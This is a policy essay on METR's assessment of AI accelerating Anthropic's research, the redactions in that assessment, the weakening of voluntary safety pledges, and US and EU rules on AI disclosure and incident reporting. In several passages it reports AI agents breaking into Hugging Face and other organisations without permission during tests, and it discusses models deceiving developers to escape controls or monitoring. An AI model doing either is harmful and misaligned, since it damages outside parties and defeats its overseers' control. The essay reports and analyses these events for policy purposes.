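Readers can see one other piece of evidence, the average uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. That figure came from emoji reactions in informal polls on the company's Slack. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the high figure is consistent with a doubled pace. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't read the unredacted report. Her argument starts from the fact that progress comes partly from computing power and partly from better software. Suppose that computing power contributes $c$ to the rate of progress and software contributes $s$. If the total rate doubles while $c$ stays the same, software has to improve faster by a factor of

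$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

This factor is 2.5 if $c$ is half as large as $s$, and 3 if they are equal. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and computing power matter equally, and computing power doesn't increase, researchers must work about $x^2$ times as fast to improve software $x$ times as fast. That gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way.

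Her estimate of 10 is close to the 12 in the polls, but she says the true value could be much higher or lower. If the pace were only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps would give an uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A reliable measurement of uplift could therefore help show whether the pace had doubled, but emoji polls aren't reliable enough, especially since METR's earlier trial found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

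### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information without METR's consent, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic made extensive cuts, removing key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. It also cut METR's detailed description of the data, leaving only a summary. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing.

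METR could sometimes say little about what was left out, because even a clear description would have revealed sensitive information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

These gaps matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other researchers might have weighed the same evidence differently, but they can't see it. That is why METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

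McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that giving other companies a "roadmap" to go faster would increase the risks that worry METR. He said the company was still weighing this trade-off. His argument is strongest for details of particular algorithms. A figure for the overall rate of algorithmic progress would presumably help rivals much less, although it might encourage them to look for similar gains.

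Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but would have liked fewer redactions. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report. If legislators kept the report confidential, this would partly answer McCandlish's concern, because they could read the evidence without revealing it to rivals.

Brinsa is more worried about delay. If an unreleased model is helping to build its successor, outsiders may not learn what the unreleased model can do until it has done much of that work. METR's study reduced the delay because it included models that Anthropic had finished training only weeks before.

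A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on the danger that models might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could redact that review or block it altogether, but it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after comments from the company but changed none of their conclusions. That review used only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November study drew on the company's research methods and plans. The greater sensitivity of that material probably explains why Anthropic treated the two so differently.

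### How independent METR was

McCandlish says METR was completely free to form its own conclusions. METR chose its methods and took no payment. According to the Associated Press, it relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In this study, METR used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

METR disclosed the most specific reasons for doubt. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason to be careful about what it says in public, even if nobody offers it money.

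It is hard to say which way this pressure would have pushed the estimate. A high figure could oblige Anthropic to adopt stronger safeguards and worry regulators more. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might have welcomed the same figure as a sign of rapid progress. Before the study began, METR's staff had also expected little acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed.

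Anthropic's control of the evidence is a more serious problem than the free tokens. As Brinsa puts it, METR controlled its methods and conclusions but not the evidence. Anthropic decided which requests to refuse and which findings readers could see. METR could correct for some of what it knew was missing, but readers can't judge whether it corrected enough.

### The two versions of the August report

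METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a recent change to the company's threshold for automated AI research. A central question was whether AI had already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

According to the public version, AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further improvement.

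In the private version, Anthropic came much closer to saying that the acceleration had exceeded a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

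The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is only 1.5%, and nobody could measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's interval three months later was dozens of times wider than that. The private version described close to even odds of being below 2, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was confident it was some way below 2, even after reading the warning about the tests.

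METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said they had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning. Both conclusions can be true, because models are supposed to cross an early-warning threshold before they become dangerous.

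In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. The August report addressed it, and METR's main criticism this time was that the public version made a close call look clearer than it was.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The revised threshold took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

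Anthropic's public position changed within about a week in November. The company said in an amended prospectus, the document a company gives potential investors before it sells shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not yet found that any current model met the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations promptly and might miss them again.

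The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, saying that the model had not met the threshold but that the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November the company amended its prospectus again to say that it had now met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner notes that both documents can be right, because the prospectus concerns the company's future research and the system card concerns a single model.

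Anthropic and Cotra therefore came to agree that the company had met the threshold, but they disagreed about whether its progress so far was enough to meet it. METR's estimate can't settle this, because if the best guess is that progress has doubled, and the true figure could easily be higher or lower, the chance that it has more than doubled is only about even. METR's word "plausible" fits those odds better than a firm yes or no.

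METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% faster than in METR's baseline period, its current pace on the index would be only about 1.6 times that faster pace. METR warned that the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October.

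METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would fall short if AI had to produce the whole doubling. But under the policy, the doubling need only be plausibly due to AI, which makes Cotra's conclusion easier to defend.

The words "or expect" do most to explain Anthropic's decision, because a company whose progress is accelerating will expect to double its pace before it can show that it has. The same words also make the August report harder to defend. Anthropic's private estimate was already just below 2, and its models were still improving rapidly. If it expected AI to speed up its research even slightly more, it arguably had grounds to say in August that it expected to reach a factor of 2. Anthropic could reply that it thought the estimate was probably too high, and that the policy doesn't require it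 to act on every expectation, however distant or uncertain.

The date matters because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. If Anthropic crossed it in July, the company finished training Models 3 and 4 and put them to work before it acknowledged that the threshold applied. In its filing, Anthropic also said that it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design future frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control.

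When McCandlish defended the redactions on 5 November, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Outsiders could check the decision in the prospectus only if that analysis gave the earlier rate Anthropic uses for comparison, the share of the increase it credits to AI, and when it expects the future models on which it based the decision.

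## The case against new duties for frontier companies

Anthropic wrote the threshold it says it has met, revised it in July and decided for itself when it applied. Opponents of new duties would leave this arrangement mostly as it is. They think companies already have good reasons to be careful, since customers avoid dangerous products and injured people can sue. They also think a law written today would probably target the wrong danger. The Trump administration and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, hold these views. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download share many of these concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can build powerful models, though they support some disclosure rules.

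### What companies have already promised

Safety frameworks are the oldest part of the voluntary system. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the companies still write most of the contents.

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing that draft after industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI,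 objected. The government kept the detailed framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It is one page long. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

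- controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test the models. A company that lied to customers about having an auditor might break ordinary laws against deception, but it could lawfully decide not to hire one. Mother Jones found that outside evaluators' access still depended on each company's policies. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met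 Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The text is consistent with Amodei's view, since the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

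### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain an unusually strong promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the protections it already had, but moved some stricter ones, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

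Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also thought politics had turned against regulation, which made it less likely that governments would hold competitors to the same standard. Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and says companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

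These difficulties matter more because companies compete. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the company that paused may lose the ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the prospect of a pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

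Some critics felt misled. A footnote in earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Commenters on his post disagreed about whether the earlier promise had implied that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did.

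Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, and still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to see it more favourably because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

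Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does commit the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. The second is when all its close competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic can't match their safeguards. The policy includes no such commitment for the case that worries people most, when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

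Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that Anthropic built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and that some other companies built similar ones. But Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge are also reasons not to rely on pledges. If competition keeps a company from being careful on its own, the obvious remedy is a rule that also binds its competitors. Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer. Its difficulty with ambiguous thresholds, however, supports the opponents of regulation, because a government inspector would find it just as hard to tell whether a model had crossed a legal threshold.

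A company can also change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of protection, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level did not require protection against them. It issued version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, less than six weeks after the February rewrite. A law would be harder to change, whether to weaken it or to correct its mistakes.

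### Whether the dangers are too uncertain

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and the most frightening predictions depend on disputed forecasts of what future systems can do. Rules written too early can miss the real problem. When Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. They now run code and control computers, so a law designed for chatbots would already look dated.

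Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies can't prevent much harm by controlling the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. The people who receive the email are better placed to stop the fraud, using spam filters and payment checks. These defenses work whichever model wrote the email, including foreign models and ones that criminals have modified. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies could leave society badly prepared if one of them made a mistake or a restricted model leaked.

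This is a good reason to invest in defences, but building them takes time. If companies are improving their models twice as fast as before, hospitals and water companies have less time to prepare for each new ability. Even with better defences, developers still need to be careful. OpenAI, for example, was the company best placed to prevent its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on weak evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they can respond. Anthropic ran into this problem when it supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and the company notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

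Uncertainty is therefore a stronger objection to limits on building AI than to rules that would produce better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and research on AI's risks. Companies hold much of the evidence about what their models can do, so the public's lack of knowledge seems a poor reason to let them withhold it.

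### Small companies and open models

Compliance often has a fixed cost, which is easier for a large company to bear. If a set of rules cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. The large company might welcome the rules if they drove the small one out of business.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. These developers can probably afford an audit, given how much that computing costs.

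Exempting small developers would not resolve the objection from advocates of open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run or modify it without permission. The developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. A rule that required either would in effect ban open publication, even for rich developers. Open models let outside researchers study AI without a company's consent, and give customers an alternative to the largest companies. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that they would also be safer, because more people could examine them.

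People who want restrictions reply that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company can block access the same day if it finds a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open model. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the tools people already have. Kapoor and other researchers found in 2024 that most studies of the misuse of open models hadn't properly compared the models with those existing tools. The comparison has to be repeated for each more capable model, which gives governments a reason to require testing before publication even if they have no reason to ban open models in general.

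The voluntary system may also favour large companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting in August about how the government would handle frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from companies with less influence. Small companies can't plan for rules they aren't allowed to read, though they may also struggle with public rules that are expensive to follow.

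### Losing the lead to China

Trump's main objection to slowing AI is that China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI wins," he has said, according to Business Standard. If Chinese developers ignored American safety rules, the United States could give up its lead without making the world's most powerful models any safer.

Rules differ in how much they would shorten the lead. If Chinese models are about six months behind, as AI 2027 estimated, delaying every new model by a month would shorten the lead by a sixth at most, and the 90 days in the first draft of Trump's order would shorten it by half. Even these figures are probably too high, because a company can keep training and using a model internally while the government examines it. A duty to report accidents would cause almost no delay, but a long halt to training would shorten the lead much more, unless China agreed to one too.

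Some duties would protect the American lead. Chinese developers could catch up quickly by stealing an American model, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the security standard meant to stop theft by states if it must do so alone. A company pays the full cost of such security but shares the benefit with the rest of the country, so without a requirement, companies will probably spend too little on it.

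Huang's position doesn't fit easily with Trump's argument. According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, he has opposed both stricter AI regulation and limits on China's access to American chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. Wanting China to depend on American chips is consistent with wanting few rules for American companies, but someone whose main concern is keeping China behind would probably restrict chip sales before objecting to safety audits.

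### Who would control the regulator

An official who can stop a company from releasing a model could use that power to punish a critic, favour a friend or influence what the model tells people about politics. This is a realistic worry. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of political neutrality, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". People who want a licensing agency have to accept that their political opponents will sometimes run it.

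A voluntary system reduces this danger only if the government leaves companies alone in practice. Officials can still pressure a company through contracts, export licences and private meetings. Under a statute, a company can at least read the rules and challenge a decision in court. The confidential review framework offers less protection, because outsiders can't tell whether the government treats every company alike. The risk of abuse is therefore a reason to prefer narrow duties with published criteria, and it counts most against an agency with broad discretion to decide who may train a model.

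### What lawsuits can and can't do

Companies already face liability for some of the harm they cause. In the United States, an injured person can sue for negligence if a company owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable precautions. If a court treats an AI system as a product, the person can also argue that it was defective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

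Liability doesn't require lawmakers to foresee each danger. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. Liability works well for harm that is fairly small and easy to trace.

It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose that a precaution would remove a probability $p$ of a disaster costing $H$. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than $pH$. A company that thinks only about lawsuits would compare the cost with

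$$p \times q \times \min(H, W),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the victims win and $W$ is the most the company can pay. Take a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and a company that could pay out its whole value of $1.25 trillion, the figure investors put on OpenAI in November. If the victims have an even chance of winning, the precaution is worth up to $10 billion to society, but lawsuits give the company a reason to spend only $625 million. The probabilities are invented, but any company that can't pay for the whole disaster has too little reason to prevent it. If the disaster brought down the courts or killed everyone, nobody could sue at all.

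The value of $q$ may also be low. A terrorist might use several models and a textbook, and the developer could argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, not the model. If the terrorist had modified an open model, a court would also have to decide whether the original developer was still responsible. The best evidence might be in records the company controls. The public knows about many of this year's break-ins because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. A victim who never learns whose agent caused the damage can't sue the developer.

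The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a company's carelessness causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for dangerous behaviour while it still had the money. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would probably require a change in the law. Another option is compulsory insurance. Congress requires nuclear plant operators to carry it, but caps their total liability and also requires licences rather than relying on liability alone. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants AI liability rules alongside mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous deployments.

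### One federal rulebook

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so several states have written their own. Technology companies want Congress to override these state laws, a step called pre-emption. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do it. He says that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states.

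CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's own economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, and gives little information about what companies now spend to comply with state laws.

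Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" with no new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws. Even so, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

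The FRONTIER Act would override less state law than the administration wants. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but general laws would still apply. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an early draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to blocking these state duties for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would be about 500 times as long after three years.

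After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal minimum instead. It would override state laws that protect people less and leave stronger ones in place. Butler also wants Congress to build on the strongest state protections. A federal minimum would not give companies the uniform rules Schruers wants, since California could still require more than Texas.

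The case for uniform rules is strong, but it doesn't justify having no duties, because Congress could make the rules uniform by matching the strictest state law across the country. Pre-emption would reduce companies' duties only if the federal law required less than the state laws it replaced. Trahan had not released the full text of her new version by late November, and her outline did not specify who would decide whether a particular state law was more protective.

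## Duties to disclose, report and be inspected

The state laws that Congress might override mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious accidents and let employees raise concerns. They don't stop anyone from building a powerful model. California has also begun setting standards for auditors who could check what the companies say. Supporters of these duties argue that outsiders can't judge the risks while companies hold most of the evidence. Their argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from two leading companies got into systems without permission.

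### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and OpenAI said that its agents had also probed US government sites.

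By November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's office was counting "dozens" of incidents, according to an announcement reprinted in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists governments, banks and private companies among the targets. No federal law required the developers to report any of these incidents.

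A reporting duty would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack sooner, because the victim noticed it before the developer did. It might have helped with the earlier breaches. If Anthropic had noticed the first one in April and reported it promptly, officials could have warned other developers months before OpenAI's test. But a reporting deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

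### What the laws already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has influenced most of the American proposals that followed. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those that with their affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year.

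Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it, so breaking a promise in the framework is illegal. But the company can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it gave the state no power to object.

The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It doesn't have to do this for models it uses only internally, such as the three recent ones in METR's study of Anthropic. For those, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on serious incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

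SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could be hard to enforce in a case like Anthropic's August risk report. The public version made a close call about the speed of Anthropic's research look clearer than it was. The state would have to find out about the private version, then convince a court that the statement was about catastrophic risk and that it was misleading despite being literally true.

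New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois's law, SB 315, as similar too. Anthropic supported all three laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

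The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice explains how in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories normally have to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and to have them withdrawn from the European market.

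| Law | Who has duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above $10^{25}$ operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
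| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want official designation | None | None, but an auditor can lose its designation | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the $1 million fine in SB 53 equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Only California's attorney general can sue for the SB 53 fine, and only large developers are liable for it. A smaller developer above the computing threshold must report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. A start-up that spends billions on research before it has much revenue could therefore avoid most of the law. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed closing this gap by covering any developer above $10^{25}$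 operations that either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### Accidents that don't count

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" depends on serious harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk counts only if it has caused harm, and the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a victim's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

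One part of the definition doesn't require any injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not have applied. But the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

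California's November proposals would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* by Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan. Most reports would be due within two days instead of 15. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been 22 July instead of 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI identified its agents.

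It is hard to decide which incidents are too small to report. Coding agents often do things that users didn't ask for, and a rule that counted every case could overwhelm the state with trivial reports. Lawmakers could require reports only when an agent enters an outside system without permission or gets around its own company's controls. This would cover the incidents of 2026 but exclude cases where an agent only edits the wrong file.

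### Employees who speak up

Employees may notice a danger before management is willing to report it. SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or is breaking the law. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update whoever made the report on the investigation each month, and inform directors every quarter.

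If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This helps employees a good deal, because the company usually has the records that would explain a dismissal.

SB 53, however, protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer outside that group who sees something alarming in a training run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors or former employees either. It also doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so it would have done little for a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The November plan would extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

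### Auditors without a mandatory audit

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor needs expertise in assessing AI risks and must manage its conflicts of interest.

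The California legislation in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. A developer that does hire one can pay it market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues the developer, a court can consider the audit, but passing it doesn't settle the case.

An early version of the bill would have given companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how it offered immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private organisation had certified. The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* compared these organisations to private credit-rating agencies and asked whether relying on them would risk a failure like the 2008 financial crisis. Lawmakers removed the immunity, which makes a lenient auditor less valuable to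 a company but also takes away the main reward for hiring any auditor.

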